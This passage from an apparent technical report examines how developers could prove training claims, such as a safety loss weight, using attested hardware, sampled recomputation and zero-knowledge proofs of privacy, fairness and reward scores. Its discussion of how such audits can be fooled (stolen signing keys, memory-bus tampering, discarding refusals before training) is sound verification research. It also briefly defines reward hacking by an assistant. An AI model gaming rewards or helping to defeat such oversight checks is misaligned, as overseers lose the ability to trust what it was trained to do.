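The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at launch. A training program normally reads its data and loss weights later, so it has to hash them itself. Reports have a small free field for this purpose, and the program can fill it with one hash that covers everything it has recorded. For the running example, with λ = 0.5 and half of the examples from the safety set, the record could look like this:

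| Part of the record | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the training program | The run used this code, which takes half of each batch from the safety set and adds λ times the safety loss |
| Hash of the configuration | λ was 0.5, and the other settings were as committed |
| Merkle roots of the two datasets | The examples came from these sets |
| Hash of the starting weights | The run began from this checkpoint |
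| Hash of the final weights | The run produced this model |

The verifier never receives the weights or the data, and the developer can also hide λ. The program reads the secret configuration, tests whether the safety weight is at least 0.5, and writes the answer into the record. This takes only one comparison and proves the same kind of condition that a zero-knowledge proof would.

Such a record covers every step, whereas an auditor who samples steps can miss a short deviation. If the measured program accepts no input except the files it hashes, undeclared data cannot reach the weights between the first hash and the last. For a single run, this is stronger evidence that the record is complete than any sampling method gives. Training before the first hash or after the last one needs its own record.

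Large runs stop when hardware fails and resume from a saved checkpoint, so a long run produces a series of records, each beginning with the hash that ended the previous one. A developer could resume twice from the same checkpoint with different data, keep the model it prefers and show only that branch. To record both attempts, the protected program would need storage that the owner cannot roll back to an earlier state.

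To connect the training record to the model customers use, the developer can also serve the model from a TEE. Gloria Z writes that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run private AI services in which the user's app checks an attestation before sending anything. If the serving program also hashed the weights it loaded, the app could compare that hash with the one in the training record.

### What a hash of secret code is worth

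All of this assumes that the verifier knows what the measured program does. If the developer publishes the measurement but keeps the code secret, the verifier knows only that some program with this hash ran. That program could hash a configuration file containing the value 0.5, ignore the file, and train with 0.05, and every signature would still be valid.

TEEs were designed largely for customers who run their own software on rented machines and so know what the program's hash should be. Gloria Z points out that when the provider wrote the code, proof that it runs unaltered doesn't show whether it protects users' data or keeps all of it. Similarly, proof that a loss function runs unaltered doesn't show what it trains the model to do.

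Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to read the code, build the program from it, and get the same hash. The build has to be reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. An auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish a signed statement that the program with this hash computes the helpfulness loss plus λ times the safety loss. The outsider would then rely on the auditor's competence as well as the chip.

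The auditor also has to check what the program can load after launch. Much training software is written in Python and run by a general-purpose interpreter. A measurement that covers only the interpreter shows that Python ran, but not which script it ran. The script, its libraries and the code sent to the GPUs all have to be measured at launch or hashed before use.

### What confidential GPUs cost

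Until recently, the main objection to attesting a large run this way was that confidential computing did not work across several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that this was not yet supported and concluded that TEEs suited small tasks on one GPU better than frontier training. It relied on an earlier source, which expected NVIDIA to add this support in its next generation of chips.

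Measurements on that next generation now exist. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with protection on and off on one machine with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed. They measured training as well:

| Model | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Extra time |
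|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, mostly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The headline figure for training, 10 to 13 per cent, excludes the 8-bit run. In this test, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit even without protection, so a developer with the same set-up would have no reason to use it. A developer whose software does run faster with 8-bit numbers might face the larger penalty.

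Asad and Grunseid attribute all the training overhead to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, since arithmetic inside each chip was as fast as before. In a standard test in which four GPUs add up their results, the transfer rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. They list this as a 10 per cent loss, but the drop is about 16 per cent. Very small messages took about four times as long. Confidential mode also switches off the detailed timing tools engineers use to tune GPU programs, because the timings could leak secrets.

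On a $100 million run, 13 per cent is about $13 million. The sampled zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is in the same range, with estimates that add up to between 9 and 24 per cent for a detailed claim about the training procedure. The TEE covers every step for that money, and the hardware is already on sale.

Nobody has shown this for a frontier run, which by Ansari's account uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and there is reason to expect it to be slower in confidential mode. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but confidential mode blocks that route, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends over a slow encrypted channel. TDISP, a new standard for attaching devices securely, should eventually restore the direct route, but the hardware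 and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it.

The machines in a large run would also have to check one another's reports before exchanging gradients. Each step averages gradients from all of them, so one unattested machine could contribute arbitrary gradients. The benchmark, by employees of a firm called Confidential.ai, did not include the time for attestation or start-up, or test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

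### Recomputing blocks of a run inside a small TEE

A developer without confidential GPUs can train on ordinary ones and use a TEE only for checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, AFTune, for customers who send their data to a provider to fine-tune a proprietary model. The customer is not allowed to see the weights, and the provider's processor TEE, which had 16 gigabytes of memory in the paper's tests, is too small to hold a large model.

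They therefore divide the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. During training, the provider stores the values that cross each block's edges: the signals passing forwards between layers, the gradients passing back, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end. It sends hashes of these values to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks to check, and the TEE loads each one, checks its inputs against the hashes, recomputes it, and reports only whether the result agrees within a tolerance for rounding.

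The provider computed those hashes itself, so checking one block alone proves little. But the block's inputs are the outputs of neighbouring blocks, which the customer might also check. The chain ends at the published hash of the base model and the customer's own data, neither of which the provider could choose afterwards. In the running example, the verifier doesn't hold the data, so the Merkle roots would have to replace the customer's copy.

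With a simple optimiser, recording made training on 2,048 examples 18 to 36 per cent slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 to 28 per cent slower for Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. Switching to the AdamW optimiser raised the overhead for Llama at the middle block size from 21 to 33 per cent. The stored values for Llama with the simple optimiser took up 146 gigabytes, or about 7 terabytes for every 100,000 examples.

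At that block size the Llama run has 128 blocks, and the TEE needs 48 seconds for each. Checking all of them would take about 100 minutes of TEE time for a run that lasted 76 seconds, though several TEEs could share the work. Most customers would check a sample. Jin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection from the number of blocks that each kind of cheating must touch:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
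|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 10%, all where data enters | 97.8% |
| Changes a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

These figures come from the sampling formula, not from staged attacks. The third row looks better than it is because only 16 of the 128 blocks receive data directly. A tenth of all blocks is about 13, so the customer would be checking most of those 16.

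Checks for a false loss weight would need similar targeting. If the provider used 0.05 throughout, only the loss calculation would be wrong, as in the sampled zero-knowledge design, so only the 16 blocks at the top of the model would fail. Checking one block from that top row would be enough to catch the false weight. Seven blocks chosen at random, enough to catch a provider that skips half the steps, would include at least one of those 16 about 62 per cent of the time.

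### Keeping the model in the TEE and the heavy work outside

A TEE can also take part in every training step without doing the computationally intensive arithmetic. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) presents a system of this kind for *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on a model. The training program limits the length of each example's gradient, averages the gradients, and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company that has promised differential privacy has a motive to leave the noise out.

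In their system an ordinary GPU computes, limits and averages the gradients. The TEE keeps the trusted copy of the weights, the optimiser state and the source of the noise, and it makes every update itself. At each step:

1. The GPU sends its averaged gradient and can no longer change it.
2. The TEE rejects the gradient if it is longer than the rules allow.
3. The TEE makes a secret random choice, and in about one step in ten it recomputes the gradient from the same examples.
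4. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights.

Training doesn't wait for the recomputation, which goes on in the background, but the TEE issues no certificate until all the checks have passed.

With one GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, the checks added between 4.4 and 14.9 per cent to the training time for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, language models that are small by current standards. Training wholly inside the processor's TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long, by extrapolation from five steps. When 10 per cent of steps are checked, the chance of catching at least one of 50 forged gradients is $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5 per cent. The checks slowed training much more for an image classifier, so those tests used lower rates. Recomputing 2 per cent of steps added 13 per cent to the training time and, by the same formula, would give a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50 forgeries.

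Any replay tolerance allows small deviations, which can add up over a run. To limit them, Ge and colleagues have the TEE add up the differences it finds in the steps it checks and stop the run if the total exceeds a limit. For GPT-2, they prove that there is at most a 5 per cent chance that deviations hidden within the tolerance exceed the equivalent of 9.5 gradients of the maximum length without stopping the run.

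Their threshold of 50 forged steps comes from experiments in which a cheating trainer steered the private model towards one trained without noise. With 50 forgeries, accuracy or the equivalent score rose by less than a point on every task but one, where it rose by 2.3. They also found no measurable extra leakage about who was in the data. A trainer who wants to expose one person's record is a different matter. If $\varepsilon$ is the promised privacy loss, $N$ the number of records, and $M$ of $T$ steps are forged, their worst case is

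$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2-1)}$$

With 50,000 records and 50 forgeries in 5,000 steps, the privacy loss could be 10,000 times what the developer promised. Ge and colleagues reply that such an attack would not improve the model, so a company seeking accuracy has little reason to try it. That is fair for such a company, but a verifier cannot determine from the certificate whether the company was seeking accuracy.

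In the running example, under a design like this, the TEE would hold the training specification and recompute one step in ten with λ = 0.5. A developer using 0.05 throughout would almost certainly fail within the first hundred steps, if the difference exceeded the tolerance. Neither hybrid needs confidential GPUs, but nobody has tested either on anything close to a frontier run.

### What the verifier has to believe about the chip

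Trusting a signed report requires trusting the maker of the chip. The maker controls the root certificate, so it could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, or a government could order it to. The maker also designs the circuits, and outsiders have no practical way to check that a finished chip matches its description. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance. A chip company has little to gain from helping a customer lie about a loss weight, but some developers make their own chips. If Google attested a run on its own processors, the company making the claim would also be issuing the certificate.

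As with Liu and Sharma's attestor, one stolen signing key is enough to forge a report of a run that never took place, and here the key can come from any genuine chip. The chip's maker can revoke the certificate once it learns of the theft. A verifier can also accept reports only from a fixed list of chips, which stops a developer from using a key stolen from any other chip, but a key from a listed chip would still work.

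Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, must also be free of exploitable mistakes. Ansari calls the record of Intel's SGX cautionary and lists attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some let attackers infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others caused faults in the calculation. Manufacturers fix many such flaws with updates, and the verifier can refuse reports from older versions. But if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into the silicon, the owner has to replace the chip.

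Discoveries of this kind hurt training records more than private chat services. A user who checks an attestation before a conversation mainly needs the hardware to be secure at that moment, but a regulator may rely on a training record for as long as the model is in use. If researchers publish a flaw two years after the run, the verifier has to ask whether the developer already knew about it.

Finally, the verifier has to believe that nobody physically tampered with the machine. A developer training in its own data centre can open its machines in private, and the developer is the party whose honesty is in doubt.

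### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that such tampering can be done with a device that costs about $50 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to read and change memory protected by Intel's SGX. They also defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, so that an altered virtual machine could still pass as genuine. The attack worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

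In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers that use the newer DDR5 memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge reports that passed verification. The affected technologies include TDX, which protected the processor side in the Blackwell benchmark. They also showed that forged processor reports undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode, because a workload can appear protected while it runs unprotected.

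Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That is defensible for their usual customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, for example, worries about hackers and other tenants, and can rely on the cloud company's guards and locks. But a developer attesting its own run could open the case without anyone seeing, and it would save far more than $1,000 by skipping an expensive safety measure.

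The hybrids have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues explicitly leave attacks on the TEE out of scope, and a provider with a stolen signing key could report that every block had passed. Ge and colleagues also assume that the TEE's protection holds.

A developer who trains on rented machines would need the cloud company's cooperation to tamper with the hardware. An auditor could also seal the machines and inspect them without warning. Ansari argues that hardware used for governance should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. He describes a proposed design called FlexHEG, in which a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip and erases its secrets if anyone breaks in. Its designers think that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several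 years to achieve.

### Customers and rival states

A hospital buying an assistant can probably accept these risks. To deceive it, the supplier would have to commit fraud by physically tampering with the hardware or using a stolen key, and could face lawsuits if an employee talked. An attested run on a cloud company's machines, with code that an independent auditor has read, would be much better evidence than the supplier's word.

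Attestation is harder to rely on between two governments that have agreed to limit AI training. Each can use a laboratory, an intelligence service and years of effort to try to defeat a chip. Each may also suspect the chip's maker, since the companies whose TEEs appear in this section are all American. Ansari finds a substantial though narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies sell today and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the hardware.

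Researchers therefore want rival states to have evidence from outside the chip as well. Ansari rates data-centre inspections and electricity readings as possible now. The readings can reveal a large cluster and give a rough estimate of its computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add network taps that the auditor owns. Ansari also discusses a proposal for both sides to build a neutral computing cluster that they both trust and use it to repeat samples of each other's training.

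Power readings can help show that no large undeclared run took place. Alone, they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. They also can't reveal a loss weight, because a run with λ = 0.05 uses as much electricity as one with λ = 0.5. To check what a declared run was training for, the two states would still have to recompute part of it or trust a chipmaker's hardware.

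## Certifying particular loss terms and rewards

Recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware could in principle certify any objective that a developer can write as a program. So far, researchers have certified only a privacy rule, fairness rules for decision trees, and the penalty terms in one popular kind of tree model. Developers usually train chat assistants toward their goals with rewards, which are harder to certify because the model writes its own training examples.

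### A privacy rule proved at every step

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, proved in zero knowledge that a training run followed the rules of differential privacy, which Ge and colleagues later enforced with a TEE. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

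$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With ε = 0.55 and δ = 1/100,000, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result to at most about 1.7 times its original value, plus δ.

The rules limit the length of each example's gradient $g_i$ to $C$, so with $C = 1$ the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). With $l$ examples in the batch and random noise $n$, the gradient used for the update is

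$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{l}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{l} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + n\right), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

The proof shows that the developer trained for the declared number of steps, each time applying this formula to a randomly chosen batch and updating the weights with the result. It also certifies the loss function, which the two sides agree on beforehand along with $C$, the noise level σ and the other settings. Anyone can calculate ε from these settings by a published method.

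Tests of the finished model cannot replace such a proof. An auditor can attack the model and measure how much it leaks, but a better attack might reveal more. In one case that Shamsabadi and colleagues cite, attacks showed an ε of 1.6 when the theoretical limit was 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every differentially private training algorithm has a counterpart that reveals the training data to anyone who knows a secret, and no feasible test of the finished model can tell the two algorithms apart.

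The noise must also stay secret, because an auditor who knew the random numbers could learn about the training data. Confidential-DPproof therefore uses the two-party method of choosing a seed, so that neither side can control the seed and only the developer knows it. The developer then proves that all the noise came from that seed.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and MNIST (handwritten digits):

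| Dataset | Running time | Test accuracy | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 100 hours | 98% | 0.74 |

The longest CIFAR-10 run had only 225 steps, each taking about 27 minutes. The private training fitted only a logistic regression to features that a public network, already trained on other images, extracted from each picture.

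The calculation of ε assumes that each batch includes each example independently at random, but the program shuffled the data and split it into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that independent sampling would add negligible overhead.

A harder problem, according to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), is that the provider chooses the training data. If a hospital entered one patient's record 1,000 times with small changes, the certified privacy bound would still hold for each row, but the bound on that patient's privacy loss could be 1,000 times larger. The paper suggests verifying that the data was generated by trusted parties independent of the provider.

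### Smaller proofs of the same rule

Only the auditor who took part can rely on a Confidential-DPproof certificate. In *VeriDP*, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026) use recursion to produce a proof that anyone can check. The proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps. They also argue that a single certificate for a whole run could conceal weakened privacy in early steps. That is hard to reconcile with Confidential-DPproof, whose proof covers every step and so should fail if any step is false. VeriDP's real advantages are public checking, a small proof and the ability to identify which step failed.

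The protocol doesn't clearly hide the model, though. The paper's overview says that model parameters stay secret, but the protocol's public inputs include the weights before each step. To keep the weights secret, a developer would have to replace them with commitments.

The developer also generates the random seed alone, from a secret number and a hash that includes its commitment to that number. Before publishing the commitment, it could try thousands of secret numbers and keep the one that produced the seed it liked best. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend mixing in public randomness from an outside source, which would prevent this if the developer had to publish its commitment before that randomness appeared.

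Confidential-DPproof adds the noise before dividing by the batch size, while VeriDP adds it afterwards. For a batch of 64, the same declared σ therefore gives 64 times as much noise in VeriDP. As with λ, a verifier needs to know the formula as well as the value of σ.

### Fairness rules and penalties in decision trees

A decision tree sorts each case by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above some amount, and gives the decision at the *leaf* where the case ends up. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) presents tree-learning algorithms that produce fair trees, and zero-knowledge proofs that a company used one of them. The tree's fairness follows from the proof that it was learned this way.

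The system supports two definitions of fairness. In lending, *demographic parity* requires lenders to approve each group at the same rate. *Equalised odds* requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. On four standard datasets, covering reoffending, crime rates, credit default and income, a company could certify its decision tree in less than two minutes.

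*Confidential-PROFITT* argues for certifying the training algorithm because fairness tests on a finished model can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Other systems certify the finished model. *FairProof* (2024) proves how fairly a neural network treats the particular person whose data is submitted. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* objects to certificates that rely on a fixed dataset, because the people who later use the service may differ from those in the data, and the provider may cheat. It checks fairness on the cases that the service actually receives. The objection also applies to a training rule, because a tree that was fair to past applicants may be unfair to future ones.

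A more direct example of a certified loss weight comes from *ZKBoost*, which proves training with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. When it adds a tree, XGBoost minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \gamma \times (\text{number of leaves}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j w_j^2$$

where $w_j$ is the value at leaf $j$. The last two terms are penalties that keep the trees simple and their values small. Both γ and λ are loss weights, and ZKBoost treats them as declared settings that the proof enforces.

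To see how, suppose that eight borrowers reach one leaf. The model so far gives each a 50 per cent chance of default, and only one defaults. XGBoost adds up the first derivatives of the loss, which here gives $G = 3$, and the second derivatives, which give $H = 2$. It then sets the size of the leaf's correction to

$$w = \frac{G}{H + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1 the correction is 1, and with λ = 4 it is 0.5. If a developer declared λ = 4 but trained with λ = 1, the leaf value would be twice as large as it should be, and the check would fail.

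ZKBoost avoids repeating the whole training procedure inside the proof. The prover already has the finished trees, so it works backwards from the leaves and shows that every leaf has the right value and every split was the best one available. It can do this for many trees in parallel. The proof requires a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of the ordinary version's on the datasets tested.

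The paper also warns of a flaw that could affect other proof systems. In a field where numbers wrap around at 101, a dishonest prover could add 60 and 60, get 19, and pass a test that the total is below 50. The proof must therefore show that each equation holds and that intermediate values stay within their proper ranges.

These privacy, fairness and penalty rules are suitable for proof because they are explicit and numerical. A program can check the length of a gradient or the value of a leaf from numbers available at that point in training, without judging what the data mean. Differential privacy also has a theorem that converts the settings of the training rule into a guarantee, while no comparable theorem converts λ = 0.5 into a stated level of safety.

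### One step of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an assistant on its own answers, using the scores from reward models. Most versions also penalise the assistant for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually a copy saved before this stage. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the running example becomes

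$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 5, and β is 0.1. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 when λ = 0.5 and 2 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 1.45 when λ = 0.05, so training would encourage this unsafe answer more strongly with the smaller λ.

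A proof of one step has to cover the following:

| Part of the step | What the developer must prove | Main work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It came from the committed set, in the committed order | A Merkle path |
| Answer | The current model wrote it, using the committed random numbers | A forward pass of the current model |
| Reward scores | The committed reward models gave this answer these scores | A forward pass of each reward model |
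| Penalty | The two probabilities are correct | A forward pass of the reference model |
| Weights | The total uses the declared λ and β | A few multiplications |
| Update | The new weights follow from the totals | Forward and backward passes, plus the optimiser |

The update needs no fundamentally new kind of proof. Liang and colleagues observe that common methods of preference training keep the same network architecture and replace the usual language-model loss with another number computed from one or two forward passes. The main additions are the answers and their scores.

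To write each word, the program draws a random number and uses it to choose among the possible words in proportion to their probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, a draw of 0.7 gives "no". The proof needs only one forward pass for the whole answer, rather than one per word, because the answer is already known. Rounding is a risk here too, because a draw very close to 0.6 could give "yes" on a GPU and "no" in a fixed-point proof, and the rest of the answer would then be different.

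The random numbers matter because a developer that can resample answers can secretly change the objective. Suppose it samples ten answers to each harmful prompt, discards the refusals and trains on the rest. Every score and weight would be as declared, but the model would never receive a reward for refusing. A shared seed, as in Confidential-DPproof, would prevent this if the proof also showed that the developer used every answer.

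Rescaling a reward changes the effect of λ, just as rescaling a loss does. If helpfulness scores range over 10 points and safety scores over 0.1, a loss weight of 0.5 gives safety almost no influence. The verifier therefore needs some information about the score ranges, even if the reward models stay secret.

### Proving the reward scores

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves reward scores without publishing the reward model. The system is designed for a marketplace where workers submit answers, one company scores them and another pays according to the scores. A training run could use the same kind of proof.

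In VRMaaS, the provider commits to the reward model's weights. For each answer, it proves every layer of the calculation with sumcheck and lookup tables, and proves that the weights used match the commitment. It also ties the proof to one request, one numerical configuration and one version of the checking program. In a test on two small models, an ordinary proof of a score remained valid after the researchers attached it to another request, changed the named model or replayed an old result. VRMaaS rejected all these substitutions. In training, this would stop a developer from attaching a harmless answer's high safety score to a harmful answer, provided the proof also covered the text itself.

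Liao and colleagues measured the time to produce a complete proof for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using a server with one NVIDIA A100 GPU:

| Reward model | Text length | Proving the calculation | Linking it to the committed weights | Total, including other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 256 tokens | 6.7 s | 37.9 s | 49.8 s |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 28.2 s | 55.4 s | 94.3 s |
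| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 14.2 s | 94.3 s | 122.9 s |
| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 20.7 s | 154.6 s | 206.1 s |

Each row is an average of one to five runs. An auditor needs 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check a proof. For the largest model, the link to the weights takes three quarters of the proving time. With that model and 1,024 tokens, this stage took 3,802 seconds in an earlier version of the software and takes 198 in the current one. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two versions ran under different conditions, but it suggests that proving times are still falling quickly.

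The proof uses a fixed-point copy of the reward model. In tests on 200 pairs of answers for each model and text length, the copy and the original gave the same answer the higher score in 93.5 to 99 per cent of pairs. This is a lenient test for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. For the largest model and longest texts, the scores differed by 2.3 points on average, and Liao and colleagues flagged that configuration as needing more precise numbers. A developer could avoid the mismatch by using the fixed-point copy during training, so that the assistant learns from the same score that is proved.

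The proof starts after the program has split the text into tokens and looked up the list of numbers that represents each one, so it doesn't show that those numbers came from the stated answer. In a marketplace, the customer could prepare the numbers, but in a training run the developer performs every step and could substitute a different answer. Liang and colleagues' design for evaluating language models includes the lookup step, so adding it here should be feasible.

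Auditors also learn a little about the hidden weights, because to check the link to the commitment they receive values that each combine all the numbers in a weight matrix. One value reveals very little, but each proof produces new ones. If an auditor received one independent value per proof for a matrix with 16.8 million entries, it would need about 16.8 million proofs to solve for the matrix by ordinary algebra. Knowing that the entries are small whole numbers might reduce the number of proofs needed. Liao and colleagues say that a different commitment or opening method could hide these values. Their compact proof for use on a blockchain doesn't expose the values, but it covers only some of the checks.

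### The cost of one update

Suppose one update scores 1,024 answers, each 512 tokens long including the prompt, with an 8-billion-weight reward model. At 206.1 seconds per score, the proofs take about 59 hours on one machine. The running example has two reward models, so the total is about 117 hours. A run of 500 such updates would take nearly seven years on one machine, or about two and a half days on 1,000 machines.

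That doesn't include proving how the assistant generated the answers or how its weights changed. If the assistant and the reference model also have 8 billion weights and their forward passes take about as long to prove as a reward model's, the total rises to roughly 234 hours per update. Proving the backward pass would add more time.

Proving the scores of all 1,024 answers together might be much faster, because they all use the same reward model. If the answers could share one link to the committed weights, the proving time for each would fall from 206 seconds to about 51, and proving one reward model's scores would take about 15 hours per update instead of 59. This saving is hypothetical, because VRMaaS combines this work only within a single request.

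An auditor could also check a sample. If the developer first commits to every answer and score, proving 100 randomly chosen scores would take under six hours. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of its scores, the sample would have a 99.4 per cent chance of exposing it. As with sampled training steps, the check would probably miss false scores if there were only a few.

Even together, VRMaaS, Liang and colleagues' evaluation of finished models, and VeriLoRA's proof of fine-tuning do not prove a full training step, because none of them shows that the assistant's answers were sampled honestly.

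### Objectives that are easier to prove

Some rewards need no reward model. In training on mathematics problems, a short program can compare the assistant's final answer with a known one and give a reward of 1 or 0. The comparison takes very few constraints, and an outsider can read the program to see what it rewards. The developer still has to prove that the sampling and the update were done correctly. This works for tasks whose answers a program can check, but whether a reply to a toxicology question is safe usually depends on judgement.

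*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. It trains directly on pairs of answers, one that a labeller preferred, $y^+$, and one that the labeller rejected, $y^-$. The loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

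where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The pairs can be fixed before the run, so the developer can commit to them in a Merkle tree and prove the step much like ordinary fine-tuning.

However, this loss contains no λ that balances helpfulness against safety. The balance depends on which pairs the developer includes, how many there are of each kind, and which answer the labellers preferred in each pair. A verifier would learn almost nothing about the balance from a proof that the developer used this loss, unless the proof also covered the data.

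### Who decides what the reward means

Even if a developer proved every score, an outsider would know only that a particular network had produced those scores. Liao and colleagues state that their system does not certify that a reward model is fair, unbiased or resistant to *reward hacking*, in which an assistant finds answers that score highly without being good. A reward model is also trained, and calling it a "safety" model doesn't explain what its developer trained it to prefer.

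The developer could also prove that the reward model was trained as claimed. This run is simpler to prove than RLHF because the labellers' comparisons are fixed before it starts. But the proof would take the labellers' choices as given. If they were instructed to prefer any refusal to any answer about drugs, the reward model would learn to penalise help for a nurse treating an overdose, and all the proofs would still be valid.

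Labellers could sign their judgements, which would show that the developer had not invented or altered them. The outsider would still need to see the labelling instructions, and perhaps a sample of the judgements, to learn what "safety" meant. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for programs that fetch information from websites. Such a program can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

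An auditor could instead test the committed reward model. It could write 1,000 pairs of answers, such as a helpful and an unhelpful reply to the nurse, and ask the developer to prove both scores for each pair. With an 8-billion-weight model and VRMaaS, this would take about 115 hours on one machine, roughly the time needed to prove both rewards for a single update. This would show how often the reward model agreed with the auditor on those pairs. It would be weaker evidence about unusual answers an assistant might discover during training, since the auditor would not have thought to include them.

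## Certifying which data shaped a model

Two developers can train with the same loss and the same λ and end up with very different assistants, because a loss only measures how well the model does on the examples it receives. An outsider may therefore care more about the data than about the formula. A developer can make four kinds of claim about its data, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What else has to be true |
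|---|---|---|
| We used this document | A Merkle path from the document to the committed dataset | The training steps drew on that dataset |
| We did not use this document | A sorted tree or a zero-knowledge set | The run used no other dataset |
| Half of the examples were safety examples | A count inside a proof, or an estimate from a random sample | The rule for recognising a safety example is sound |
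| We used nothing else | An unbroken chain of verified steps from the initial weights to the final ones | The initial weights hide no earlier training |

### Looking up a document in a tree of eight

Take a dataset of eight documents whose hashes, to keep things readable, are two-digit numbers. The developer sorts the hashes and builds a Merkle tree over them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
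|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 07 | 19 | 23 | 41 | 58 | 66 | 80 | 94 |

The hash of the first two entries together is $N_{12}$, the hash of $N_{12}$ and $N_{34}$ is $N_{1234}$, and so on up to the root, which the developer publishes.

To prove that the document in position 4 is in the dataset, the developer gives the verifier the document and the hashes 23, $N_{12}$ and $N_{5678}$. The verifier hashes the document and gets 41. It combines 23 with 41 to get $N_{34}$, then $N_{12}$ with $N_{34}$ to get $N_{1234}$, then $N_{1234}$ with $N_{5678}$ to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the document is in the dataset.

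To prove that it trained on a document, a developer has to show that a particular training step included the document and that the step was part of the run. Showing that the document is in the dataset isn't enough, because a document can be in a dataset without entering a batch.

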